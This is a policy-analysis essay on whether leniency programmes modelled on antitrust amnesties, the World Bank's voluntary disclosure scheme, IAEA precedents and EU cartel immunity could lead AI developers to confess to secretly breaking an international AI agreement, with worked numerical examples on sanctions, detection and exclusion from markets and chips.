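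Marco Colino (2017), in *The Perks of Being a Whistleblower*, doubts that firms will confess to avoid Hong Kong's modest fines when their victims can still sue them for damages. Her study is a legal analysis and does not measure how often firms applied. The law was little more than a year old when she wrote, and it was not publicly known whether anyone had applied. She also found other reasons to stay away: applicants had to sign a written confession, the authority could end the deal on loosely defined grounds, and it might share their evidence with foreign enforcers. The low fines may matter less in Hong Kong, where over 98 per cent of businesses are small or medium-sized, because a fine based on local sales can hurt a firm that sells nowhere else, but it would hardly trouble an AI developer with customers all over the world.

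Brazil's experience fits the theory better. The country introduced leniency in 2000, when its law already provided for prison terms and for fines of up to 30 per cent of turnover. According to UNCTAD, the first application came only in October 2003, the year the authorities began imposing large fines. By mid-2009 they had signed about 15 leniency agreements. UNCTAD argues that the penalty that matters is the one firms expect, whatever the statutory maximum, and for three years Brazilian firms had little reason to expect a heavy one. But the authorities carried out two surprise raids in 2003 and agreed to work with the police and prosecutors, so firms also had more reason to fear discovery.

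South Africa reached its first significant cartel settlements in 2003 and 2004, one of them for 20 million rand. It adopted a leniency programme in February 2004 and received an application the same year. By September 2009 it had received 54. More than two-thirds arrived in the twelve months to June 2009, after the authority revised the programme to make it more predictable. Heavier penalties may have brought in the first applicants, but they do not explain the later surge.

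Firms can escape a penalty even where the law provides for one. Russia's leniency programme, introduced in 2007, let several firms apply together, and in one case 37 insurance companies did. The authority accepted their application and fined none of them. Russia changed the law in 2009 so that only the first applicant could benefit.

UNCTAD concludes that a country may reasonably do without a leniency programme if it does not actively and significantly punish cartels. It adds that a member of an international cartel has little time to apply, and may not want to endanger its immunity in a large market by confessing in a small one. A developer might likewise confess to the European Union first, and to a weak international body later, if at all.

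The international figures are consistent with this. UNCTAD cites an estimate that authorities granted 133 full immunities in cases against cartels uncovered with the help of leniency between 1990 and 2008. The estimate covers only cartels that affected at least two continents. The European Commission, the United States and Canada granted 105 of these immunities. OECD (2022) data show a similar concentration, with the 20 most active leniency programmes receiving 91.2 per cent of all applications between 2015 and 2020.

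But the busiest programmes also tend to be older. In *The future of leniency programmes*, a background paper for the OECD, Lapenta (2023) found that the 20 OECD programmes with the most applications averaged 14 to 17 years old, while the least active averaged six. In Latin America and the Caribbean, only three of the 13 jurisdictions with a programme received at least one application a year, and programmes less than ten years old typically received fewer than five. Firms may need time to learn how a programme works and to see whether the authority keeps its promises. The authority may also get better at catching cartels over time.

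Heavy penalties do not guarantee applications either. Across the OECD, applications fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2021. Lapenta discusses possible causes including damages claims, the administrative burden of applying, and authorities that had come to rely on leniency and neglected their own investigations. Neither he nor UNCTAD isolated the effect of penalty size. Their evidence is consistent with low penalties deterring applicants, but applicants may also have stayed away because the authorities were new and untested.

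Like Spagnolo, Marco Colino suggests paying firms to confess, especially where penalties are modest. An AI body with no fines to waive could try this if its member states supplied the money. In the worked example with a sanction of 20, it would have to pay the developer more than 93.6 to make confessing the better choice. The real payment might have to be very large, because a lead in AI can be worth a great deal. Offering payment could also encourage a developer to break the rules so that it could be paid for confessing.

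### What treaty bodies can do to a violator

International bodies that police dangerous technologies have more power to investigate than to punish. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements for lessons about AI. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report to its 35-state board. If the board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it can withdraw the agency's assistance and report the state to the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but each government has to carry out the sanctions under its own law.

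The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and, on paper, stronger rights of entry. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, and the other state cannot refuse it. But no member requested one in the first 25 years after the chemical weapons treaty came into force in 1997. The organisation's members suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges after Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections. That was a mild penalty for using a banned weapon, and a developer would hardly fear an equivalent one.

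Both organisations deal with states, not with companies or their managers. The International Criminal Court can sentence individuals to long prison terms, but it has no jurisdiction over companies and no police force, so it relies on governments to make arrests. Governments do not always cooperate. Mongolia, a member of the court, received Vladimir Putin in September 2024 despite the court's warrant for him. States would also have to amend the court's founding treaty to make breaking an AI agreement a crime it could try. Even an AI body with criminal penalties might therefore be unable to threaten executives who stayed in their own country.

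### South Korea, Libya and Iran

A body can attract confessions without having penalties of its own. The IAEA has none, yet South Korea and Libya both disclosed nuclear violations to it, and its board treated both mildly.

South Korea came forward in August 2004 and told the agency that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers in 2000 to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium. Some of it was enriched to 77 per cent, not far below the level usual in weapons. South Korea later acknowledged that researchers had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. The government said the scientists had carried out the laser experiments without its knowledge.

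Discovery was already likely. In February 2004 South Korea had brought into force an Additional Protocol, which required it to declare more of its nuclear research and give inspectors wider access. It had earlier refused inspectors' request to see laser facilities, and their samples had shown traces of plutonium. South Korea's position had therefore changed since the experiments, much as a cartel's does in Motta and Polo's model once an inquiry opens. In November the agency's director general called the undeclared work a matter of serious concern. The board agreed, but noted that the quantities were small and there was no sign of continuing experiments. It did not report South Korea to the Security Council.

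Libya had hidden much more before it announced, in December 2003, that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had sold it uranium enrichment equipment and documents on how to build a nuclear bomb. Libyan officials had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March, when the two countries invaded Iraq. In October, Western governments seized enrichment equipment from a ship bound for Libya. In March 2004 the IAEA's board found that Libya had broken its obligations, but it praised Libya's cooperation and asked the director general to report the matter to the Security Council for information only. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions on Libya that year.

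Iran disclosed its activities only after others had exposed them. An exiled opposition group revealed its secret nuclear work in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount, and inspectors then found violations. Iran gave the agency what it called a full account in October 2003, and the board held off on formally finding Iran in non-compliance while European governments negotiated. The board made that finding in 2005 and reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and UN sanctions followed.

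The outcomes of the three cases rank in severity as they would under a leniency programme. South Korea volunteered much of its information and escaped a formal finding, while Iran made its main declaration after it was exposed and eventually faced sanctions. But South Korea's experiments were also tiny, and it was an ally of the United States, which had great influence on the board. Iran had built a far larger programme, and the United States suspected that it wanted a weapon. The board might have treated the two countries much as it did even if neither had confessed.

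None of this was leniency in the antitrust sense, because the agency had made no general promise in advance to states that reported themselves. Libya came closest, because it negotiated its terms before disclosing its programme, and its evidence helped to expose Khan's network, as a cartel member's evidence exposes the other members. But it negotiated with the United States and Britain, which could threaten and reward it. The agency verified what Libya handed over and formalised the settlement.

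The board could still offer some leniency, because it decided whether to report a state and in what terms. South Korea depended on foreign trade and had a large nuclear industry, so it had good reason to avoid a hostile report. A body without sanctions can therefore have something to forgive if its findings lead others to act. But the cases confirm that somebody has to be able to impose a penalty.

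An international body that relies on governments to impose sanctions may be unable to guarantee relief from them. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, even though inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had found that Iran was keeping to the terms. The agency had no power to prevent this. A developer that confessed to an AI body would face a similar risk if the power to penalise it lay with a government that had not agreed to waive the penalty.

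### Why states might refuse to create heavy penalties

Heavy penalties of its own would give the AI body something to forgive, but states would have to agree to them. A heavier penalty can discourage a state from joining even if it expects its developers to obey.

Suppose a state is deciding whether to bring its leading developer under an agreement. Membership is worth V to the developer, mainly because its rivals would accept the same limits, and obeying the rules costs it C. The body catches a cheat and imposes a sanction S with probability p, but with probability e it wrongly imposes S on a developer that has obeyed. B is again the gain from breaking the rules, which here includes the cost of obeying that a cheat avoids.

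An honest developer is better off inside the agreement if:

V − C > e × S

Once inside, it does better by obeying than by cheating if:

(p − e) × S > B

So the sanction has to be large enough to deter cheating but small enough for honest developers to accept the risk of a mistake:

B ÷ (p − e) < S < (V − C) ÷ e

Suppose membership is worth 30, obeying costs 20, and the body wrongly punishes 2 per cent of honest developers. For the lone developer in the earlier example (p = 0.15, B = 40), the sanction then has to exceed 40 ÷ (0.15 − 0.02), or about 308, to deter cheating. If it exceeds (30 − 20) ÷ 0.02, or 500, the state stays out. The table changes these numbers one at a time.

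| Change to the example | Sanction needed to deter cheating | Highest sanction the state would accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 308 | 500 |
| Membership worth 25 instead of 30 | 308 | 250 |
| Wrongful punishment in 4% of cases instead of 2% | 364 | 250 |
| Cheats caught 32% of the time instead of 15% | 133 | 500 |

If membership is worth only 25, or if the body wrongly punishes 4 per cent of honest developers, no sanction can both deter cheating and keep the state as a member. Better detection helps deter cheating without making membership less attractive. Leniency could provide some of that improvement. In the earlier example, the chance of discovery is 32 per cent when a partner may confess.

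Drawing a confession takes a larger sanction than deterring a violation, because a developer that confesses still bears its remaining exposure. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the state would accept the sanction of 312.5 needed to draw a confession from a developer with a partner, but not the sanction of about 667 needed for one acting alone. This suggests that an agreement mild enough for states to join might get no confessions from lone violators.

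The value of membership also depends on who else has joined. Suppose membership is worth 50 when the agreement covers every leading developer, and proportionately less when it covers fewer. With a sanction of 308, a state would join once the agreement covered about 52 per cent of them. With a sanction of 500, it would wait for 60 per cent. If every state waits for the others, the agreement may never start. Starting with lighter penalties and raising them as more states join might therefore work better, though the body would have little to forgive in its early years.

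In this model, only the risk of punishing an innocent developer limits how heavy the sanction can be. Without that risk, an honest developer would not care how heavy it was. Reliable evidence and a fair appeal could therefore make states more willing to accept severe penalties. But governments may still refuse because they fear that rivals will influence the body's findings, or because they want to be able to break the agreement themselves. Some object even to inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal inspection system, and Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one proposed verification method because it might expose companies' proprietary information.

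Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, doubts that the largest powers would join an international AI body. He calls proposals for a worldwide AI regulator unwise and unlikely to work, because no major power will agree in advance to hold back its capabilities while adversaries advance theirs, openly or in secret. In the model's terms, he expects membership to be worth little and cheats to escape. He accepts that treaties and sanctions can help with some malicious uses of AI, but prefers informal rules and continuous communication among governments, companies and professional bodies, which would give a developer little reason to confess.

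The history of arms control counts partly against Thierer's prediction. The United States, China and Russia all joined the chemical weapons treaty and accepted its inspectors, although each had reason to suspect the others. But chemical weapons were of little military use to them by the 1990s, while the United States and China both see advanced AI as central to their future power.

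## International bodies that already offer firms leniency

Two international bodies have their own penalties and will waive them for firms that confess. The World Bank, which lends to developing countries, can bar a firm from the contracts it finances. The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, can fine companies from any country for cartels that affect the EU market. Neither can imprison anyone. Leniency therefore does not have to come from a state, but an AI body might lack contracts to withhold or the legal authority to fine companies.

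### How the World Bank punishes firms

The World Bank lends mainly to governments, which hire firms to build roads, power lines and water systems. Its founding articles require it to make sure borrowers spend the money as intended. In a 2011 information note, the Bank cites this duty as the legal basis for punishing firms that commit fraud or pay bribes on its projects. The duty also limits what the Bank can punish. For example, the Bank does not debar firms for evading taxes, because that does not affect its loans.

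The Bank's investigators, the Integrity Vice Presidency, send their evidence to a separate official, who decides whether it is sufficient. If it is, the official recommends a sanction and can suspend the firm from new contracts in the meantime. The firm can accept the recommendation or take the case to a Sanctions Board, which reviews it from scratch. The Bank does not need the firm's consent to any of this, because its anti-corruption rules are part of its agreements with borrowers.

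The usual sanction is debarment, which excludes a firm from contracts the Bank finances. In 2011 debarment normally lasted at least three years and ended only once the firm showed that it had met the Bank's conditions, typically by running a satisfactory compliance programme. The Bank publishes the names of debarred firms. It does not sanction governments or officials acting for them.

A firm debarred by one development bank can also lose business with others. In April 2010 the World Bank and the African, Asian, European and Inter-American development banks agreed to enforce one another's debarments of more than a year, a practice known as cross-debarment. A bank can opt out in a particular case, but the World Bank expected that to happen very rarely.

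An example with invented numbers shows how much cross-debarment can matter. Suppose a contractor earns a profit of 20 a year from projects that the five banks finance, including 8 from World Bank projects. A three-year debarment would cost it 24 if only the World Bank enforced it, and 60 if all five did. Suppose also that confessing would spare the contractor debarment but cost it 12 in legal fees, monitoring and contracts it could no longer win with bribes. If only the World Bank enforced the debarment, the contractor would gain by confessing only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 50 per cent. With cross-debarment, that threshold would fall to 20 per cent.

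The World Bank investigates only a small share of the complaints it receives. In the year to June 2025, it received 4,268 complaints, of which 371 were actionable, and opened 65 investigations of outside parties, according to *The World Bank Group* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the Bank's annual sanctions report. Its investigators submitted 19 cases for sanctions. The Bank also enforced 20 debarments by other development banks and notified those banks of 26 of its own. Mayer Brown puts the number of settlements at 19 in one place and 20 in another. The World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion* lists 20 firms and individuals that it sanctioned through settlements that year.

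A firm can win on appeal. The Sanctions Board decided two appeals in the same year and cleared the firms and the individual involved. An AI body could set up a similar board to hear appeals fairly, which might reassure its member states.

The Bank's sanctions reach firms from powerful countries. Of the 850 firms and individuals it sanctioned over public-sector projects in fiscal years 2007 to 2025, 87 were from China, more than from any other country, and 19 were from the United States.

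### The Voluntary Disclosure Program

On 1 August 2006 the World Bank (2006) announced a programme for firms that wanted to confess misconduct before it was detected. By then the Bank had publicly debarred more than 330 firms and individuals. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2006) told its clients that the Antitrust Division's amnesty was the only equivalent one offered by the US Department of Justice.

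A firm had to accept the fixed conditions in the World Bank's *Voluntary Disclosure Program (VDP) Terms & Conditions*. Within 30 days it had to list every Bank-financed contract that it had signed or that had been in effect over the previous five years. Once the Bank had approved the list, the firm had 60 days to mark the contracts it believed involved fraud, bribery, collusion or coercion. The Bank could investigate the unmarked contracts at its own expense and reclassify them.

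The firm then investigated the tainted contracts itself, normally within six months, and gave the Bank a full report with supporting documents. The Bank had a year to verify the report. It first checked up to 30 per cent of the tainted contracts and could check more if the results did not satisfy it. The firm paid the outside costs of this check. It also had to improve its compliance programme as the Bank required and pay an independent monitor to review it every year for three years. The agreement ended two years after the monitor's last report. If every stage took its full time, the process would last about seven years.

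In return, the Bank promised not to sanction the firm for the misconduct it disclosed. The firm could go on bidding for contracts, and the Bank would keep the firm's participation confidential. But if the firm hid evidence, failed to carry out its compliance programme or went back to paying bribes, it faced a mandatory ten-year debarment. That was more than three times the normal minimum in 2011, so a firm that joined but confessed to only part of its misconduct could end up much worse off than one that had kept quiet.

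This harsh penalty could also put firms off, because incomplete disclosure counted as a breach and a company with dozens of subsidiaries could hardly be certain that it had found every bribe. The terms did allow for some mistakes. An accused firm had 30 days to respond and could offer to put things right within a further 45. It was also not in breach if an employee had broken company policy for personal gain and hidden this from managers, as long as the firm reported and dealt with the misconduct once it found out.

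A participating firm still faced some legal risk. The Bank kept its right to pursue claims under its contracts, and it could not stop national prosecutors from bringing charges. Pascale Dubois, the programme's acting manager, and Jason Matechak, a lawyer, wrote in International Government Contractor, a trade publication, that the Bank would not give participants' data to the US Department of Justice if asked. The programme's terms, however, allowed the Bank to disclose a firm's participation where the law required it, and to give member countries what the firm had revealed. The Bank would normally give 14 days' notice and would use its "best efforts" to conceal the source. It offered no witness protection, even though the officials a firm exposed might belong to the government receiving the information.

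Unlike the US antitrust programme, the Bank's was open to more than one firm involved in the same misconduct, but a firm could not join once the Bank was actively investigating it. Dubois and Matechak described a wider rule that also excluded firms under investigation in any relevant country. Participants had to name others involved in the misconduct they disclosed and report any further misconduct by other firms that came to their attention. A firm that waited might therefore be shut out if a partner joined first and named it, setting off an investigation. So the programme could create a race between partners without limiting immunity to one of them.

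### What firms disclosed, and whether they still can

CorpWatch's *Firms admit paying bribes in World Bank program* reported, from an interview with Dubois, that a "healthy" number of companies had admitted paying bribes, but gave no figure. The companies said they had paid officials to win contracts, get them amended and get paid for their work. The bribes included cash, luxury travel, SUVs and school fees for officials' children. The Bank told the governments concerned what it had learned, including who had taken the bribes, and could suspend a project if a government did nothing.

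So a body that could not prosecute anyone did obtain confessions to serious crimes, but it is much less clear how many. Dubois was promoting a new programme, and the Bank's sanctions data leave out firms that joined and kept to the terms, because those firms were never sanctioned. It is hard for outsiders to tell how well the programme worked because of the secrecy that made it attractive.

The early response to such a programme may also be a poor guide to how it performs over time. The first participants could confess to bribes they had paid before the programme existed. Firms that break the rules later already know the terms, and in Motta and Polo's model such firms confess only if something changes. A new programme may therefore attract confessions to a backlog of old offences and few after that. An AI body would have no such backlog if it offered leniency from the day its agreement took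 effect.

Weak national enforcement probably made it easier for firms to confess. Frank Vogl, a founder of the anti-corruption group Transparency International, told CorpWatch that few of the 36 countries that had ratified the OECD's convention against foreign bribery had investigated or prosecuted anyone under it. A firm that confessed could therefore often avoid the penalty it had most reason to fear, losing the Bank's business, with little risk of a criminal case. Other critics thought the terms too generous. Beatrice Edwards of the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers, objected that countries were still repaying, with interest, the loans for projects these firms had corrupted.

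It is unclear whether firms can still join the World Bank's programme. The Bank's *Sanctions Proceedings and Settlements in Bank Financed Projects* (2023) still defines the programme and treats breaches of its terms as grounds for sanctions. The Bank's investment insurance arm adopted procedures with similar provisions in December 2025. But the World Bank's *Sanctions System*, a web page that collects the current rules, lists the programme's 2006 terms among its background documents. The Bank would also need rules on breaches even if it had stopped admitting firms, because it can debar a former participant for misconduct during the programme that comes to light afterwards.

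### CNTIC and the difference between settling and confessing

The Bank publishes much more about firms that settle. On 27 May 2026 the World Bank (2026) announced that it had debarred China National Technical Import & Export Corporation (CNTIC), a state-owned engineering and trading company in Beijing, for 18 months. CNTIC had bid for work on electricity projects in Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Maldives without disclosing its other contract commitments or its litigation history. In Pakistan it had also concealed commissions it intended to pay third parties and misrepresented key personnel.

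CNTIC accepted responsibility in a settlement. The Bank shortened the debarment because the company had cooperated and taken its own corrective steps. The debarment lasts at least 18 months and ends only if CNTIC sets up a compliance programme that follows the Bank's guidelines. CNTIC has also promised to keep cooperating with the Bank's investigators. The debarment covers any firm CNTIC controls, and the other development banks can enforce it too.

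The case shows that an international body can get a company owned by a powerful state to admit misconduct and accept a public penalty, but not that the company would have come forward by itself. The Bank did not announce how the case began, but a firm can negotiate a settlement at any point from the investigation until the Sanctions Board rules. Once an investigation is under way, staying silent is unlikely to keep the misconduct hidden.

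| | Voluntary disclosure | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| When the firm comes forward | Before the Bank investigates it | During an investigation or sanctions case |
| Penalty for the misconduct | None | Usually debarment, which cooperation can shorten |
| Publicity | The Bank keeps the firm's name secret | The Bank publishes the name and the sanction |
| Main benefit to the Bank | It may learn of misconduct it had not suspected | It can close a case sooner and may learn more |

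Settlements account for 263 of the 850 sanctions between 2007 and 2025, or 31 per cent. In fiscal year 2025, the Bank debarred 16 firms and individuals through settlements, for minimum terms averaging about 28 months. The average was about 30 months for the 12 that did not contest the sanction the Bank's official had recommended. Four others settled and avoided debarment, provided that they met the Bank's conditions. These figures do not measure how much a firm gains by settling, because some cases were far more serious than others.

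An AI body would benefit from settlements, especially if its inspectors found suspicious power records but could not prove what a developer had trained. The developer's cooperation could then save months of argument and help identify others who had helped. But the body would have to find something before it could settle, so the Bank's many settlements are weak evidence that an AI body could use leniency to uncover violations it did not suspect.

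### The European Commission's cartel programme

The European Commission promises full immunity to the first cartel member that reports. Companies that received it avoided about €10 billion in fines in the 16 years from 2006, according to PYMNTS's *Companies that alerted the EU to cartels dodged 10B in fines*.

The Commission's powers over firms come from treaties and EU laws that apply directly in member states. According to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024), the Commission imposed more than €42 billion in antitrust fines between May 2004 and August 2024, and the EU's courts upheld about €37 billion of them. These totals include fines for abuse of market power as well as for cartels.

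If a company will not pay a fine, the European Commission can collect it through national debt-collection procedures under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The national authority may check only that the Commission's decision is authentic, and only the EU's Court of Justice can suspend collection. The Commission therefore does not have to persuade each government that its fine is justified.

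The European Commission's cartel fines in 2025 came to about €860 million, going by the cases in its *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026). The Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million over the recycling of old vehicles. It fined two food delivery companies, Delivery Hero and Glovo, €329 million, and several makers of car batteries and their trade association about €72 million. It also fined Alchem International, an Indian company, and its Hong Kong subsidiary €489,000 for taking part in a cartel in a pharmaceutical ingredient for more than 12 years.

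Article 299 does not help the Commission seize property in India or Hong Kong. The Commission's leverage over foreign companies, like the US Antitrust Division's, comes from their need to do business in its territory.

The Commission reports a "significant number" of leniency applications but no total. Applications fell for several years, and The Legal 500's *EU Cartels* (2025), a guide for lawyers, still described them as declining in April 2025. But Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), another legal guide, reports a recent recovery and describes the Commission's open cartel cases as evenly divided between those that began with a leniency application and those the Commission started itself. According to Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* (2026), Asian companies have also begun to apply again after several years in which none did.

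Chambers suggests that companies may have returned because they can now better predict how much private damages claims will cost. If so, a firm may be willing to confess even if it remains exposed to large claims, as long as it can estimate their size. The Commission has not tried to remove that exposure. Its cartel chief, Maria Jaspers, firmly opposed a British proposal to protect the first company to confess from all private damages claims, Jones Day reports.

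The European Commission has also tried to depend less on confessions. It screens markets for suspicious patterns, gathers information from market contacts and other authorities, and takes tips from individuals. In its report on 2025, the Commission explains that these methods let it act without a leniency application, including in markets where firms have less reason to cooperate. They also make silence riskier for firms deciding whether to apply.

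As Hammond noted, the European Commission can get companies to confess without threatening anyone with prison. But in competition law it has many of the powers of a national enforcer. It can raid companies' offices, impose very large fines and collect them through the legal systems of 27 countries. Its record is therefore not evidence that leniency would work for a body that can threaten neither prison nor heavy fines.

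### What an AI body could borrow

The World Bank's disclosure procedure would be the easiest part of its programme to copy. An AI body could ask a developer to list every training run above a certain size in the past five years and mark those that broke the agreement. Inspectors could check a sample of the unmarked runs against records of power use and computing time, then examine some of the marked runs in detail. An independent monitor could stay at the developer for several years. This procedure would suit a developer that broke the agreement alone, since the Bank's programme does not require a second violator.

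Under the Bank's terms, a firm that disclosed an imminent threat to health or safety also had to act promptly to remove it. An AI body would need a similar rule, because a developer might confess to building a dangerous model that it still has. It would also need a severe penalty for false or partial confessions. The Bank could threaten ten years' debarment because the firms wanted its contracts.

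The Commission's power would be much harder to reproduce. States would have to let an AI body's decisions bind companies inside their borders, accept a common court and order their own authorities to collect the fines. EU members agreed to this as part of a much wider union. A group of willing states might do something similar for AI, and the EU's AI Act already sets binding rules for developers. A worldwide version would also need the United States and China to agree.

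Power like the World Bank's would require less from states, because the body could set conditions on its own money without a new law in each country. It might run a shared computing centre, or pay developers to build models for medicine and science, and exclude those that broke the agreement. Exclusion could matter a great deal to a university laboratory or a small company, but the leading developers would probably lose little, because they can raise money from investors and rent or build their own data centres.

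In the earlier worked example, a developer with a partner would gain by confessing only if the sanction cost it more than $312.5 million. A three-year debarment would cost that much only if the developer earned about $104 million a year in profit from the body, and a ten-year debarment only if it earned about $31 million a year. States would have to fund contracts this profitable for each leading developer before the threat of losing them meant much.

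The Bank punishes only misconduct connected with its own operations. An AI body that did the same could exclude a developer for misusing the shared computing centre, but not for a secret training run in the developer's own data centre. So the body's contracts would also have to make its support conditional on compliance with the whole agreement.

Cross-debarment could increase the penalty without giving the body more money. The five development banks made exclusion a heavier penalty by agreeing to enforce one another's decisions. States could likewise agree to act on an AI body's findings by withholding things that developers need far more than the body's contracts, such as chips or access to markets.

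## The view that access to markets and chips could serve as the penalty

Several proposals for governing AI would have governments close their markets to AI that fell short of common standards, or refuse to sell the chips needed to make it. The World Bank has contracts it can withhold, but an international AI body would not need any, because its member governments would impose the penalty.

These proposals are designed to get states and companies to follow rules, not to draw confessions, so leniency would have to be added. How well it would fit depends on who loses access to markets and chips and who makes that decision.

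### Who would impose the penalty

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose jurisdictional certification, in which an International AI Organization would check whether a state had written common oversight standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states. The ban could even cover a car designed with such AI. Members could also refuse to export chips and AI models to those states.

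Member governments, not the organisation, would enforce the trade bans, and home states would license and penalise their own developers. Trager and colleagues take the idea partly from shipping and aviation. The International Maritime Organization has no enforcement powers, but ports can detain or turn away ships from states that break its key standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if the country fails to meet international safety standards. The scheme offers no reduced penalty to developers that report themselves.

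Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr would apply the penalty to companies. In a Project Syndicate article, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they suggest that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union set joint conditions for access to their combined markets. Developers would have to test their systems before release and undergo independent audits, and any that refused would lose access to customers in those countries. PYMNTS's summary does not mention leniency.

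*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI with other members, and keep advanced chips from states outside the agreement. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced AI hardware and software. O'Keefe does not propose leniency for developers that confess. He mentions leniency only as a worry that governments might go easy on their national champions.

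Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go furthest in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but states outside the agreement normally could not buy any.

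This draft comes closest to giving an international body a penalty it could use against a particular developer. Its technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips, including transfers within a country, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every training run above 10²² operations. The body could therefore hold up a violator's chip orders, and the inspectors could hold up its training runs. Scher and colleagues, however, present these powers as safeguards and leave the punishment of researchers to national law. A government that discovered an illegal run would have to halt and report it. The draft also provides a secure channel for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident, but its articles on training, chips and research give no immunity to anyone who reports.

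### How leniency could be added

The simplest way for members to add leniency would be to exclude developers individually. If two developers had hidden a training run together, the first to report it could keep selling in members' markets and buying chips, while the other would be barred from both for several years.

Trager and colleagues suggest making exclusion nearly automatic by requiring a state to write the trade bans into its own law before it can be certified. Governments would then enforce the bans by default, and would need political effort to avoid enforcing them. A leniency program could adopt this rule and also make certification depend on states keeping their markets open to any developer that had received leniency.

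A developer granted leniency would keep market access only for its permitted products, since selling the forbidden model would defeat the agreement. Letting it buy chips would be riskier, because it has already broken the rules and could use the chips to do so again. The body might allow only replacements for worn-out chips until inspectors had checked the developer's records.

Exclusion has one advantage over a fine because the excluded company's customers have to go elsewhere, and some could go to the developer that confessed. In the earlier worked example, confessing costs a developer $100 million. Suppose that exclusion costs its partner $500 million in profit and that the developer that confessed gains a fifth of that. This $100 million gain would cancel the cost of confessing, so even a small risk of discovery would be reason enough to confess. The same gain could tempt a developer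 to accuse a rival falsely, so the body would have to demand records that it could check for itself.

If a developer acted alone, the body would have no partner to exclude, so it could offer the developer only a milder penalty, such as a shorter exclusion or continued access under close supervision.

### Why punishing a state could silence its firms

Certifying states creates a problem that excluding firms does not. Suppose that a developer's confession led members to withdraw its home state's certification. Let L be the value of the market access the developer would lose, and d its chance of discovery if it keeps quiet. B is still its gain from continuing the violation and R its remaining exposure, apart from the lost access. Confessing would pay only if:

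d × L > L + B + R

This can never hold, because d cannot exceed 1. A silent developer might lose its foreign customers, while one that confessed would certainly lose them. A larger market would give a developer a stronger reason to keep quiet.

The home state would have even more at stake. If its AI companies earned $2 billion a year in members' markets, and the guilty developer earned $200 million of that, the state could lose ten times as much as the developer. Its other AI companies, which had done nothing wrong, would share the government's interest in keeping the violation secret.

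Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would judge a state's laws and its capacity to enforce them, much as the Federal Aviation Administration assesses a country's oversight and leaves individual airlines to that country. A state would not be decertified every time one of its companies broke a rule, so one that dealt properly with a confession could keep its certification. But a huge undeclared training run would suggest that the national regulator had not been watching, and the regulator could not be sure how the organisation would respond.

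The national regulator would also be well placed to suppress a confession. Trager and colleagues want national regulators to act as a "firewall" between developers and the international organisation, so that trade secrets do not leak to rival countries. A confession would therefore normally reach the national regulator first, and the organisation might learn only what that regulator chose to pass on.

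The organisation could reduce this problem by treating a state's prompt report of a confession as evidence that the state's enforcement worked. It could decertify only governments that hid violations or took part in them. South Korea was treated mildly after it reported its own scientists to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is somewhat encouraging, though its violations were small.

Developers could also confess directly to the international organisation. Trager and colleagues would let it monitor firms directly when a state requests this, mainly to help countries that cannot afford a regulator. They also consider making such monitoring a condition of trade, but warn that this would be controversial and could make a state's certification less valuable. The countries with the most advanced developers would probably be the last to accept direct monitoring, because they have the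 most secrets to protect.

### How much access a developer would have to lose

Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year in profit in the coalition's markets and would lose all of it during a three-year exclusion, which makes the sanction $600 million. The table keeps the other numbers from the earlier example, including the 32 per cent chance of discovery, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected penalty for silence | Cost of confessing | Better choice |
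|---|---|---|---|
| None | 192 | 100 | Confess |
| Only half the market excludes violators | 96 | 100 | Stay silent |
| No partner | 90 | 100 | Stay silent |
| Developer earns 50 a year because most users download its models free | 48 | 100 | Stay silent |
| A fifth of the market excludes the developer even after it confesses | 192 | 220 | Stay silent |
| Confession costs the home state its certification for three years | 192 | 700 | Stay silent |
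| Continuing the violation is worth 400 instead of 40 | 192 | 460 | Stay silent |

For confessing to be worthwhile, the threatened loss of access would have to be just over three times as large as the loss from confessing for a developer with a partner, and almost seven times as large for a developer acting alone.

These multiples matter because a lead in AI could be worth far more than $40 million. If it were worth $4 billion, a developer with a partner would confess only if exclusion cost it more than about $12.7 billion, or about $4.2 billion in lost profit a year for three years. A developer acting alone would have to lose about $9 billion a year. A company that thought it was close to a decisive advantage over its rivals might not confess however large the commercial loss.

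It is unclear whether the leading developers earn enough abroad for exclusion to hurt this much. O'Keefe does not estimate it, and PYMNTS's summary of LaForge and Orr gives no figure. Current profit may understate the harm, since a young company that spends everything it earns could still lose investors if it lost the markets where they expected it to grow. Unlike a fixed fine, exclusion would become more costly as the company's foreign business grew.

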